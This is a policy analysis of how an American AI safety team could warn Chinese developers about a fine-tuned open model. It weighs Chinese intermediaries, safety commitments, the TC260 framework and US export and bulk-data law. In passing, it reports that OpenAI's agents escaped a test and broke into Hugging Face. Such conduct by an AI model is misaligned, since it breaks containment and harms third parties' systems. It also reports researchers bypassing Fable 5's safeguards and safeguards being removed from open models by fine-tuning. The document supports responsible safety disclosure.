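CnAISDA's strength is its people, who include Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and Xue Lan, who advises China's cabinet. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, speaks for it in public. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known scientists to warn about AI, attended a plenary session that CnAISDA held at Shanghai's World AI Conference in July 2025. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, the head of a state-affiliated think tank warned at the session that people could misuse AI to make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons.

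A sender can also cite the document CnAISDA presented in Paris, which calls for early warning thresholds for AI systems that could cause catastrophe and for ways to stop dangerous models from spreading. Fu has argued that open models are easier to misuse but that their transparency helps people find problems. A warning from outsiders who tested an open model is an example of that benefit. But CnAISDA was built to speak for China abroad. It could help a foreign company reach a senior scientist, but it is less likely to get an engineer to look at a model within eleven days.

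Shanghai AI Laboratory has the skills to check the finding. Its researchers built SALAD-Bench, a set of tests that covers whether models help with biological, chemical and cyber weapons, and its OpenCompass testing platform is widely used. In 2025 it published, with Concordia AI, a framework for managing frontier risks, along with test results for Chinese and foreign models. Elmgren and colleagues report that the laboratory used Inspect, UK AISI's testing software. If the American team also uses Inspect, the laboratory could repeat the experiment without having to convert much.

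The laboratory leads a working group on safety testing under an association that China's internet regulator manages. According to a 2024 presentation that Elmgren and Guest cite, its members included Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, Alibaba's cloud business and SenseTime. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu were not on the list. The group also included the national computer emergency response team. The laboratory helped draft a testing guide with a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. A team that sends the laboratory detailed test questions has to consider that those questions could reach other organisations.

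Concordia AI is the most natural go-between, because much of its work is introducing Chinese and foreign experts to each other. One of its staff, Kwan Yee Ng, is a named contributor to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). In March 2024, Concordia AI and CAICT asked Chinese organisations for examples of good practice in frontier safety. Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, lists Bengio, Xue Lan and Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, among the participants in the organisation's July 2026 forum in Shanghai.

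None of those three works for a commercial developer, so the forum is better evidence of access to scientists than of access to the people who decide when DeepSeek publishes a model. Concordia AI also runs a platform that monitors frontier risks, and in August 2026 it reported that several models had crossed a key threshold. A company whose model did badly there may see Concordia AI as a critic, but it already has a reason to know of the organization.

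### Choosing a route

The case for a state-linked body is strongest when a problem affects many companies. If the team found that the same few hours of fine-tuning worked on Qwen, GLM and Kimi models, Concordia AI would have to find a contact at each company, while the alliance could raise the problem with all of its members and with the cloud companies that host the models.

That reach creates two problems. First, a technical message may become an official one. Officials from Shanghai's city government and a centre under the state planning commission spoke at CnAISDA's 2025 plenary, and a body that represents China abroad may feel it needs instructions before it answers an American company about a dangerous Chinese model. The developer, which might have repaired the fault quietly, then has to consider how its reply looks to the government. Second, the exchange might interfere with the incident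 channel that the two governments are setting up.

The government may also see whatever the team sends. CAICT's experts help draft policy and often publish articles that set out the industry ministry's views, so the team should assume that the ministry can read anything CAICT receives. Chinese law may separately require organisations, including private ones, to share information, so Concordia AI's independence lowers this risk but doesn't remove it.

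In the case of the single model, the team would do best to write to the developer first and, if that fails, ask Concordia AI for a contact there. Concordia AI needs to know only the model's version and that the team has a safety finding. It doesn't need the two-page summary, which can go straight to the developer once someone there has replied. Shanghai AI Laboratory becomes useful if the developer disputes the finding and both sides want a Chinese institution to check it. The alliance is the better choice once the weights are public and the urgent job is to reach the hosts. No intermediary should receive the classifier code or the user chat logs, because an introduction requires neither.

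### Signs that a counterpart cannot deliver the developer

Even a sincere, well-connected intermediary can have no way to reach the team that trains the model, and several signs of this appear early.

- It can't name anyone at the developer, or it names the company without a person. Membership of the alliance is poor evidence of a working relationship when hundreds of other companies belong too.
- The company people it knows are in the wrong department. When Shanghai AI Laboratory and others launched a dialogue on AI safety in 2024, Alibaba and Tencent took part through their research institutes, according to the West Bund Dialogue's founding document. Staff there may have no say over a model's release.
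- It answers a request with an event. A seat on a panel next July is no use to a team that needs a reply this week, and neither is a place in CAICT's next round of tests.
- It claims to be China's official safety institute. In 2024 several groups competed for that role, and websites appeared that purported to represent one, as Singer and colleagues report. The team should ask which developers the body has worked with and confirm the answer with one of them.
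- It wants the test questions before it will pass on a message. A body that can reach the developer only has to forward a request for a call.

The quickest way to check an intermediary's access is to ask for a short call, on a set date, with someone from the developer's model or security team. If the intermediary can't arrange one, the team that asked has lost a few days and disclosed almost nothing.

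## The safety commitments Chinese developers have signed, and how to check them

An intermediary can find the right engineer, but that engineer still has to persuade colleagues to spend time on an American competitor's complaint. It helps if the safety team can point to a promise the company has already made. Chinese developers have signed two main texts, the Seoul commitments and the Alliance commitments. They overlap considerably, but only the Seoul signatories promised to hold back a model they can't make safe enough. Checking that promise requires looking beyond the signatures, because by December 2025 none of the Chinese companies that made it had published the safety framework that was supposed to go with it.

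### The Seoul commitments

The British and South Korean governments announced the commitments on May 21, 2024, as their AI summit opened in Seoul. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists 16 signatories, of which Zhipu is the only Chinese company. Nine are American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, xAI and Inflection AI. The other six are Cohere of Canada, Mistral AI of France, Naver and Samsung Electronics of South Korea, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates.

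The organisers had wanted more Chinese companies to sign. Singer (2025) explains in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* that the drafters approached Chinese companies after realising that an international arrangement would need to include China, the second country building frontier models. He doesn't name the companies or say why they didn't sign, but he cautions against assuming that they weren't interested.

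The list has grown once. On February 7, 2025, the British government added Nvidia, the Californian start-up Magic, and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI, according to MLex (2025). This brought the total to 20 companies, three of them Chinese. The official page, the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), shows no later update.

Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) calls for each framework to state the thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how the company chose them, and give examples. The framework must also describe what the company will do when a model reaches a threshold. "In the extreme", the company will not develop or deploy the model at all if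 it can't bring the risk back below the threshold.

This is more concrete than most voluntary promises, because an outsider can check whether the document exists and whether it contains any thresholds. But there are several ways to sign the text and give up very little:

- Each company chooses its own thresholds.
- A company may change its approach later, as long as it explains the change in public. It could weaken its framework and still comply.
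- It may withhold information that would increase risk or reveal too much of commercial value.
- The commitments apply only to frontier models, which the text defines as those that match or exceed the most advanced. A developer six to eight months behind the Americans could argue that its models don't qualify, although that would be an awkward argument for a company that advertises them as world-class.

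The text also names a company's "home government" as a trusted recipient of details too sensitive to publish. For Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, that means the Chinese government. Passing such material on is part of what these companies promised to do, which matters for any American team that sends them unpublished test results.

### The Alliance commitments

The AIIA released its own text in December 2024. The China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) names 17 companies:

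- the large technology groups Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei and Ant Group, and ByteDance's cloud business, Volcano Engine
- the model developers DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI
- the older AI companies iFlytek, SenseTime, Megvii and Fourth Paradigm
- the security company 360
- the state telecoms operator China Mobile and the AI subsidiary of another, China Telecom.

A search for "DeepSeek" in the English translation finds nothing, because the translator rendered the company's legal name literally as "Beijing DeepQuest". MiniMax appears as Shanghai Xiyu. Searching for a company's registered Chinese name is safer.

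Moonshot is not among the 17 and didn't sign the Seoul commitments, so a team with a warning about a Kimi model can't cite either text. The alliance calls the 17 the "first companies to sign", so others may have joined since. The alliance's pledges on AI agents are a separate text, so their 13 signatories shouldn't be added to this list.

Chinese companies may take the alliance's text more seriously than its voluntary status suggests, because those that sign it could reasonably see it as an early version of a future rule. Singer points out that the recommendations and industry pledge the alliance's working groups produced in 2019 and 2020 became the basis for Chinese regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

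That can also narrow what companies do. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), an account of conversations around the World AI Conference in Shanghai, found that Chinese frontier laboratories generally treat safety as a compliance matter rather than a research priority of their own. It also found that the authorities concentrate on information security and on whether AI-generated content follows state rules. If both findings are right, companies will work hardest on the parts of the commitments that officials inspect, which may not include preventing models from helping someone make a biological weapon.

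### The two texts compared

| Subject | Seoul commitments | Alliance commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Risk thresholds | Define the level at which a severe risk is intolerable, explain the choice, and monitor how close each model is | Define "realistic safety risk baselines"; no duty to publish or explain them |
| Promise not to deploy | Do not develop or deploy a model if its risks can't be kept below the thresholds | None |
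| Red-teaming | Internal and external, for severe and novel threats | Before each release or update; for large models, priority to general abilities and to uses such as education, healthcare, finance and law |
| Security of weights | Protect unreleased weights against hackers and insiders | No mention of weights; encrypt operational data, control access to it and test infrastructure for weaknesses |
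| Transparency | Publish a safety framework and report each model's capabilities and limits; share more detail with trusted actors | Disclose safety measures, capabilities, limits and risks, for instance in model documents or service agreements |
| Safety teams | Assign roles, responsibilities and enough resources | Name a leader responsible for safety and set up specialised teams |
| Research | Prioritise research on the risks frontier AI poses to society | Study bias and "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots; share the findings publicly |
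| Reporting | Work toward information sharing; encourage outsiders to find and report faults | Identify and report weaknesses in infrastructure; have a plan for infrastructure incidents |
| Open models | No separate clause | Adopt "appropriate safety measures" for open-source releases |

Singer and, later, Elmgren and colleagues emphasise how similar the two texts are. Singer thinks the Chinese drafters used Seoul as their model because some of the wording is so close. The texts are similar on red-teaming and transparency, but they differ on whether a company commits to holding back a dangerous model. DeepSeek signed only the Alliance text, so it has promised to test its models and describe their risks, but not to stop if the tests produce a particular result.

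Singer suggests that red lines were omitted because they could look too restrictive at a time when Beijing wants AI to help the economy and is wary of seeming to over-regulate after its earlier crackdown on technology companies. Unfamiliarity with the idea is a less likely explanation, because the framework that Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in July 2025 includes such a rule: a developer should suspend work on a model in the "red zone", or its deployment, until it has reduced the risk. A later report from the World Internet Conference, summarised in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, proposed international emergency procedures that include halting a model's deployment, though neither document commits a company to anything.

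The Alliance text's clause on open-source releases fits the case of the fine-tuned model better than anything in the Seoul text. The clause's word "appropriate" is vague, but the team can fairly ask whether the developer's own red team tried fine-tuning the model before publishing the weights. The duty to name a leader responsible for safety is also useful, since the team can ask for that person. If the developer is Zhipu, MiniMax or 01.AI, the team can add that the company promised at Seoul to encourage outsiders to report faults.

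### Was there a second round?

On July 26, 2025, at CnAISDA's plenary in Shanghai, CAICT and several other institutions released an expanded version of the December text, called the China AI Safety Commitments Framework. The new material covers international cooperation and frontier risks, according to CAICT's announcement, which Secrss reposted with the Chinese and English texts.

The first five commitments are almost unchanged. The sixth changed more than the announcement suggests. In December, companies promised to study "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots. The July version replaces this with a promise to assess how people might misuse AI in high-risk settings, which makes it stronger on misuse but weaker on loss of control, at least on paper. It also adds a seventh commitment, to take part in international dialogue and exchange experience in identifying, assessing and reducing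 risks. Nothing else in these texts comes as close to a Chinese promise to talk to a foreign safety team.

It is disputed whether any company has made that promise. Elmgren and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that DeepSeek and other important companies were "conspicuously absent" from this second round of commitments. A reader commented below the article that this was highly misleading, because the framework was only the alliance's plan for follow-up work and so nobody had signed it. The reader added that DeepSeek and other major companies had disclosed in July 2025 how they had carried out the original commitments, seven months after signing them, and linked to a CAICT web page.

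The document CAICT announced reads more like a pledge than a work plan. It has numbered commitments, and CnAISDA's member institutions say in it that they "solemnly launch" it and will treat it as a code of conduct. But those institutions are not AI companies, and the announcement names no company that signed. CAICT says that it will now work with "the signing companies" on disclosure and testing, which could mean only the original 17. This evidence doesn't justify treating DeepSeek's absence as a refusal, or telling DeepSeek that it has promised to exchange safety information with foreigners. The quickest way to find out who signed is to ask CAICT for a dated list of signatories.

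The July disclosures could be of more practical use than the argument about them, because without them the alliance has only signatures as evidence. But they are still the companies' own accounts, made to the body that drafted the pledge. A disclosure that names the safety lead, the tests and the scores would be decent evidence, while a description of internal procedures would be much weaker because outsiders cannot tell whether anyone follows them.

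### How to check a signatory

The first step is to check that the company's name is on the list of signatories for the text in question. The same check applies to two later texts, the company commitments from India's 2026 AI summit and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. Signing the Seoul or Alliance commitments doesn't make a company a signatory to either. A reader can assume that a Chinese developer hasn't joined unless it appears on the organisers' current list. The four remaining steps take perhaps an afternoon.

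1. Find the published safety framework. It should be the company's own document and should deal with severe risks, such as help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks or loss of control. A page of ethical principles isn't enough, and neither is a CAICT certificate.
2. Look for thresholds in it. The Seoul text has a good test for these: it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached them. "We will not release unsafe models" fails. A threshold passes if an outsider holding the test results could say which side of it the model falls on.
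3. Look for test results with each release. Check the last two or three models, since one good report may be an exception. Note who ran the tests. If the weights are public, note also whether the testers fine-tuned the model first.
4. Look for an outside test that names the model and explains the method. It should come from someone the company doesn't control.

On the third step, Concordia AI found that five of ten leading Chinese developers had published safety results with at least one release in the past year. A company counts even if it published none with its other models, and "safety results" can mean very different things in China, where many tests are about content. Five is therefore best read as an upper limit on how many of the ten would pass the step as described here.

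Concordia AI is also a good place to start on the fourth. Its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform tracks cyberattack, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks in models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. According to *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*, the platform exists because developers' assessments of themselves follow no common standard and nobody independent verifies them. In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. CAICT tests more companies' products, but its results are anonymous, so they can't be used to check a particular signatory.

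### How the signatories have done

METR, an American non-profit that studies the dangers of frontier models, tracks the frameworks. In December 2025 its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies that had published one: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. That leaves eight of the 20 Seoul signatories without one, ten months after the deadline. The eight are all three Chinese signatories, IBM, Inflection AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Mistral, the only signatory from the European Union. Nine of the eleven American signatories had published a framework.

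**Zhipu** has had the longest to comply. Its chief executive, Peng Zhang, said on the day of the announcement that it was "imperative" to put robust safety measures first. The company then missed the deadline by at least ten months, and Elmgren and colleagues judged in October 2025 that none of the Chinese Seoul signatories had fulfilled their promises. Zhipu has done more since, including Tang Jie's safety plan and the staged release of GLM-5.3. Both are useful, but neither is a threshold. CAISI has also tested GLM models, but Zhipu deserves limited credit for that because anyone can test a model whose weights are public.

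**MiniMax** signed the Seoul text three days before the French summit opened, so nobody could fairly have expected it to publish a framework on time. Its failure to publish one by December 2025 is harder to excuse. Nvidia signed on the same day and, like MiniMax, appeared on an earlier list of companies without a framework in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, but it had published one by then. CAICT's named results of July 2025 included none of MiniMax's models. MiniMax has the thinnest record of the four companies considered here, partly because outsiders have given it much less attention.

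**DeepSeek** never promised a framework with thresholds, so the first two steps show only that it has none on METR's list. It is fairer to judge it by the Alliance text, which commits it to having a named safety lead, red-teaming models before release and publicly reporting each model's risks. It went further in autumn 2026, when it commissioned the outside assessment of V4 Pro. That is better recent evidence than anything Zhipu or MiniMax can offer, even though both signed the stricter text.

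**OpenAI**, the American company used for comparison, passes all four steps. It adopted its Preparedness Framework before the Seoul summit. It publishes risk ratings with its models; Singer notes that it rated the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks of its o1 model "medium". The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) placed OpenAI among its top three companies, and first for risk assessment because of the breadth of its tests. Yet in the same summer OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face. Passing the four steps shows that a company looks for dangers and tells people what it finds, but not that it has its systems under control.

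These findings can go out of date quickly. A list from December 2025 would miss any framework that Zhipu or MiniMax published in 2026, so a team should ask the company for its current framework before accusing it of having none.

### What Framework 3.0 asks of developers

Chinese developers that signed neither text still have official guidance. On September 14, 2026, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, released version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, as Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, guided the work. TC260 published earlier versions in 2024 and 2025.

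TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) sorts risks into three groups: faults in the technology, dangers in how people use it, and wider effects on society, including AI that escapes human control. It recommends technical and managerial measures against each, with separate guidelines for developers, deployers, operators and users. The committee also wants research towards agreed rules for catastrophic risks, and warns that self-improving AI may develop faster than people can foresee or control.

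The most detailed advice is about agents. According to OhmyNews, an organisation should give each agent its own identity and only the permissions it needs, and a human should approve high-risk operations. When the organisation retires an agent, it should withdraw the agent's credentials and shut down any processes left running. Version 3.0 also introduces five grades of risk and a regulatory sandbox, in which companies that meet entry conditions can try out new products with some protection from liability.

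In a short passage that describes the safety team's problem almost exactly, TC260 says that people may remove, weaken or bypass the safety mechanisms of open-source models, and that nobody can fix every copy with an update. The team could quote this in its two-page summary to present its finding as an example of a risk that a Chinese standards body has already recognised. That is easier to raise inside a Chinese company than an American rival's opinion. The same paragraph also criticises closed models, because outsiders can't easily audit their safety rules. American companies may dislike this criticism, but it makes the passage look less like an attack on Chinese practice.

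A company that wants to cite one paragraph would be unwise to endorse the whole document. TC260 also counts foreign export controls as a safety risk, on the grounds that they can cut off supplies of chips and software. OhmyNews sees in this a basic difference between the two countries. In its view, both Washington and Beijing worry about technology that escapes human control, but Beijing also worries about technology that disturbs the order of state and society. An American company that praised the framework in general terms could be quoted against its own government's chip policy.

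Framework 3.0 is guidance from a standards committee and does not bind companies. The foreign ministry said it sets out recommendations, according to PTI. The Carnegie Endowment wrote that version 2.0 was not a binding regulatory document but could preview technical standards and possibly regulations. According to OhmyNews, the framework usually feeds into national standards, which feed into rules for each industry and then into what companies do. Its recommendations gain legal force only if officials write them into a law, a regulation or a mandatory standard.

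The advice on agents is the closest to becoming binding. China has begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). In May 2026 the internet regulator, the state planning commission and the industry ministry had already told developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. An American team with a finding about a Chinese agent can therefore expect the developer's compliance staff to take an interest. A finding about fine-tuned open weights is backed only by the recommendation for now. That paragraph of Framework 3.0 is still the best text the team could cite to Moonshot, which signed neither set of commitments.

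## What US export law lets a safety team share

Before the team quotes Framework 3.0 to Moonshot, or writes to anyone else in China, its company's lawyers will ask whether US export law allows the message. The law almost certainly allows the team to send the two-page summary. It is much harder to tell whether the team can send the unpublished test results, and the main legal problem with the chat logs comes from a different law.

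The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) govern exports of civilian goods, software and technology with possible military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. An export lawyer starts with BIS's *Part 734*, which sets the scope of the EAR, because a company has no duties under the regulations if neither the item nor the activity is within that scope.

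### Is the item covered at all?

In the text current on August 17, 2026, the EAR cover almost everything in the United States and almost everything of US origin anywhere in the world. A laboratory therefore can't avoid them by sending a US-origin file from its London office. But as Rozenshtein explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the EAR cover information only if it is "technology", meaning information necessary to develop or use an item that the EAR cover.

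The two-page summary probably isn't "technology" under the EAR, because its description is too general for anyone to build or operate much with it. The lawyer could also argue that it falls under the regulations' exclusion for "non-proprietary system descriptions". A table of test scores is much like the summary, but test results that include a model's full answers about a dangerous task may contain the kind of information the EAR control. The classifier code is software, which the EAR cover unless the laboratory publishes it.

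Even when the export regulations cover an item, a company needs a licence to share it only if another part of the regulations requires one for that item, destination, recipient or use.

### Has the team published it, or does it mean to?

The EAR stop applying to technology and software once they are available to the public with no restriction on further distribution. Posting them on an open website is enough, as is distributing them without limits at a conference open to the interested public. There are exceptions for some encryption software and for files used to make guns. Under the EAR, a team that has posted a safety paper on an open website can send it to any Chinese developer and repeat its contents in an email.

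The exclusion applies even before publication. An author can send a manuscript, dataset or algorithm to foreign co-authors, editors and reviewers, to researchers doing fundamental research, or to the organisers of an open conference, provided the author intends the material to become public if it is accepted.

The EAR has a separate exclusion for fundamental research, which means research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results are ordinarily published and shared widely, and for which the researchers have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. BIS's older guidance, *Deemed Exports FAQs*, adds that research intended for publication counts even if no journal ever accepts it. Both companies and universities can use this exclusion, but if a company decides to keep a result to itself, that result becomes subject to the EAR again.

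The team gives up both exclusions for the test questions by keeping them secret. The same is true of classifier code that the laboratory treats as proprietary.

The law is less clear on delayed publication. Security researchers often report a flaw privately to the software maker and publish after it is fixed. If the team is free to publish and has decided to, it has a good argument that its results remain fundamental research while it waits. The argument is weaker if managers can veto the paper. BIS accepts a short review to protect patents, or a sponsor's check for confidential information that the sponsor supplied, but a general veto is neither. The team could show a draft to CAISI first without losing the exclusion, because voluntary review by the US government is allowed if the team follows its outcome.

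### How does BIS classify it?

If the item is still covered, the lawyer looks for it on the Commerce Control List, where each entry has a code and a set of reasons for control. Anything covered but not on the list is "EAR99". An American company can usually send EAR99 items to a private company in China without a licence, unless the rules restrict the recipient or the intended use.

The classifier is probably EAR99, since it only filters text, though the lawyer would check whether the code includes any encryption functions. The classification of the test results depends on which dangerous task the model was tested on. The list has entries for technology to produce certain biological agents and to develop intrusion software, which attackers use to get into computers, so someone who understands the subject has to read the model's answers before the team shares them.

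If the task is a cyberattack, the intrusion software entry has an exception for vulnerability disclosure, which means reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it. This fits the team's purpose well, but the exception suits ordinary software flaws, and it is uncertain whether a model's failure to refuse a request after fine-tuning counts as one.

A company in doubt can ask BIS for a classification or an advisory opinion. If the question involves a developer like Moonshot, the company might not get an answer before the developer releases its model's weights. BIS also warns companies not to treat either one as a ruling on whether the EAR cover the item.

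### Where is it going, to whom and for what?

Many items on the list need a licence for export to China but not to close American allies. Exporters also need a licence to send even EAR99 items to foreign organisations on BIS's Entity List.

The last question is how the recipient will use the material. BIS restricts exports for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, for missiles and for some military-intelligence work. The regulations also restrict what Americans do to support such work, wherever they are, so the lawyer has to consider the team's own conduct as well as the file. Repairing a safeguard is an innocent use for a commercial developer, but the lawyer may want to know whether a Seoul signatory such as Zhipu would pass the material to the Chinese government. A short written statement of who will see the material and why would help.

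### Chinese colleagues and closed workshops

If an American company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States, BIS treats this as a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. A company releases technology when it lets someone inspect it or explains it to them, aloud or in writing.

A "foreign person" here is, roughly, anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so a Chinese citizen with a green card is not one. A release to a Chinese citizen on a work visa is an export to China. An engineer who was born in China and later became a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian, so a release to her is an export to Canada.

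Even then, the laboratory needs a licence only for technology it couldn't send to China without one. The Chinese engineer on the visa can read published research and normally work on EAR99 code. A laboratory that has classified its materials under the export rules can show its Chinese staff most of them. If it hasn't, its managers may keep those staff away from safety work altogether, although the law doesn't require this.

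Closed workshops work in much the same way. An invitation-only meeting isn't open to the interested public, so what a speaker says there doesn't count as published unless it was already public. Explaining controlled technology to a Chinese guest is a deemed export if the guest is in San Francisco and an ordinary export if the guest joins by video from Beijing. Speakers can share opinions, priorities and published results without difficulty, but an unplanned answer to a technical question could disclose controlled technology. They can avoid this by clearing their slides beforehand and offering to answer anything else in writing.

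The regulations don't treat a properly encrypted file as an export while nobody else can read it, but sharing the key requires the same permission as sharing the contents.

### Model weights

None of the team's four items contains the weights of a frontier model, but people who say that American law forbids AI exchange with China are often thinking of such weights.

In January 2025 BIS added entry 4E091 to the control list for the weights of the most advanced closed models. It applied to those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. BIS used the amount of computing as a proxy for a model's ability. A companion rule covered weights, including fine-tuned versions, that foreign developers produced with certain controlled hardware, whatever the destination. Both were part of the AI Diffusion Rule, the Biden administration's framework for exports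 of advanced chips and models.

Companies had until May 15, 2025, to begin complying with the AI Diffusion Rule. Two days earlier, Commerce announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it, but it hasn't completed the rescission. BIS sent a final rule to the White House in February 2026 and withdrew it in March, according to *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026), on the blog Chemical Facility Security News. In May, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, examined Commerce's announcement in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026). According to the law firm Pillsbury, GAO concluded that the planned rescission was not yet a final action, that the rule was still in the federal code, and that the decision not to enforce it was itself a rule that Commerce should have sent to Congress.

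The companion rule was still in BIS's text on August 17. Lawyers who call the AI Diffusion Rule "rescinded", as Rozenshtein does, are right about the government's policy but not about the text. The text still controls closed weights above the threshold, though the government has said it will not enforce those controls. A careful company would not send such weights to China based only on a press release. Published weights fall outside the EAR, so Meta could release Llama worldwide. A safeguard classifier is usually a small model, so its weights should be far below the threshold.

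### The suspension of June 2026

At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department about two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 was on general sale. Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, offered to a smaller group of customers. Commerce ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had about 90 minutes to comply and could not check nationality in real time, the law firm Spencer Fane writes in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic therefore switched both models off for everyone.

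BIS used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. These letters take effect at once. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that BIS has used them fairly regularly for chips and chipmaking equipment going to China, and the law firm HSF Kramer (2026) says BIS is using them more often. But another law firm, Mayer Brown (2026), calls a worldwide requirement that covers every foreign person and every use "without precedent".

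The letter's legal basis was also odd. It cited a rule about military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including China and Russia, and a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter didn't explain which military-intelligence uses the models served, and questions whether using a model is an export. Users get answers to their questions but never see the weights or source code. BIS itself said in 2016 that merely potential access to technology is not a release of it.

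Commerce could reply that distillation lets users copy a model's abilities. The article responds that a skilled person can also reverse-engineer a finished program into something like its source code, yet the EAR still exclude finished programs from deemed exports. This seems the better reading of the existing rules, and the House of Representatives apparently agreed, since it passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to extend export law to remote use. No court had ruled on the question when the article appeared, although a customer with employees in Canada had sued on June 23.

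The suspension began with a safety finding by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software vulnerabilities and write demonstration code that exploited them. Anthropic replied that the vulnerabilities it had seen were minor and that other public models could find them too. In late June, Commerce let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees (Reddie, 2026). It withdrew the remaining controls on June 30, 18 days after the letter, but reserved the right to reimpose them. Anthropic had promised to look for and address security risks, work with the government on release standards, and report malicious activity.

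The order didn't concern warnings about another company's model and wouldn't have stopped the team from writing to Moonshot. It matters to the team for two reasons. First, a private letter can change a company's duties within hours, and the published regulations won't show it, so the lawyer has to ask whether the company has received one. Second, the episode gives companies a reason to keep quiet about jailbreaks, because a tester's finding that was meant to help fix a model led to the model going offline. The order also kept Anthropic's foreign staff from using the model for eighteen days or a little less, even if they were the people best placed to repair it.

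It also makes it riskier for an American laboratory to give Chinese researchers private access to a closed model for safety testing. The laboratory would be relying on the view that using a model is not an export, and the government has shown it is willing to dispute that view.

### Chat logs and the bulk-data rule

A separate Justice Department rule, in force since April 2025, restricts commercial transactions that would give companies or people in China, and in a few other countries, access to sensitive personal data about large numbers of Americans. The threshold is more than 10,000 people over twelve months for health or financial data, and more than 100,000 for combinations of personal identifiers, such as a name linked to a device number. The rule also covers anonymised and encrypted data, so removing names doesn't exempt a dataset.

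The team would need perhaps a few hundred conversations to show how people disguise their requests, well below these thresholds. A full export of logs could exceed them, since people tell chatbots about their illnesses and debts. Even then, it is uncertain whether the rule would apply. It prohibits selling or licensing bulk data to a Chinese company, and "similar commercial transactions". Giving data away for safety reasons may not count as a commercial transaction, but a swap in which each laboratory gives the other something useful looks more like one.

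The rule also differs from the EAR in whose access it restricts. It generally does not restrict access by a Chinese citizen who lives and works in the United States, whereas the EAR's deemed-export rule depends on citizenship and residency status. A company that applies the same test for both will misclassify some of its staff.

Even if the logs stay under the thresholds, there may be reasons not to send them. The users never agreed to it, and the company's privacy terms may forbid it. The team could rewrite the requests to remove details that identify the user while preserving how each request was disguised.

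### The four items

The table applies when the Chinese developer is private and not on the Entity List, and the American team has received no special letter from BIS.

| Item | Do the EAR cover it? | Classification | Destination and use | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-page summary | Probably not, as it contains no technology | Doesn't arise | Doesn't arise | Send it |
| Unpublished test results and questions | Scores alone, probably not; questions and full answers, quite possibly | **Uncertain.** Depends on the dangerous task | China needs a licence for many listed items; ask who will see the results | Send the scores; hold the rest until an expert and a lawyer have read it |
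| Safeguard classifier code | Yes, unless the laboratory publishes it | Probably EAR99; check for encryption | Usually no licence for an ordinary commercial use | Probably lawful; the company may object for commercial reasons |
| User chat logs | Mostly not, though dangerous answers in them may be | **Uncertain** for those answers | The bulk-data rule may apply to large sets; **uncertain** for a free transfer | Don't send them; rewrite the requests |

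Whether the team may share the test results remains uncertain, largely because of the model's own answers. Another article in Just Security argues that frontier models can probably already generate technical information that is controlled under the EAR or the State Department's separate rules on weapons. Neither set of rules was designed for machines that write such information on request. If the fine-tuned model explained how to make a pathogen more dangerous, the EAR might cover the explanation even though a Chinese model produced it, because the team generated it in the United States and hasn't published it.

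The developer doesn't need most of that. It already has the model, and its engineers can produce the bad answers themselves if the team describes the fine-tuning and the general kind of question.

### Is it the law or caution that stops exchange?

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) do not impose a blanket ban on American companies discussing safety with Chinese developers, though some people at those companies believe they do. The regulations allow the most useful first message, everything a company is willing to publish, and most conversation at a workshop. The firm prohibitions mostly cover things a safety team shouldn't want to send anyway, such as working instructions for a weapon.

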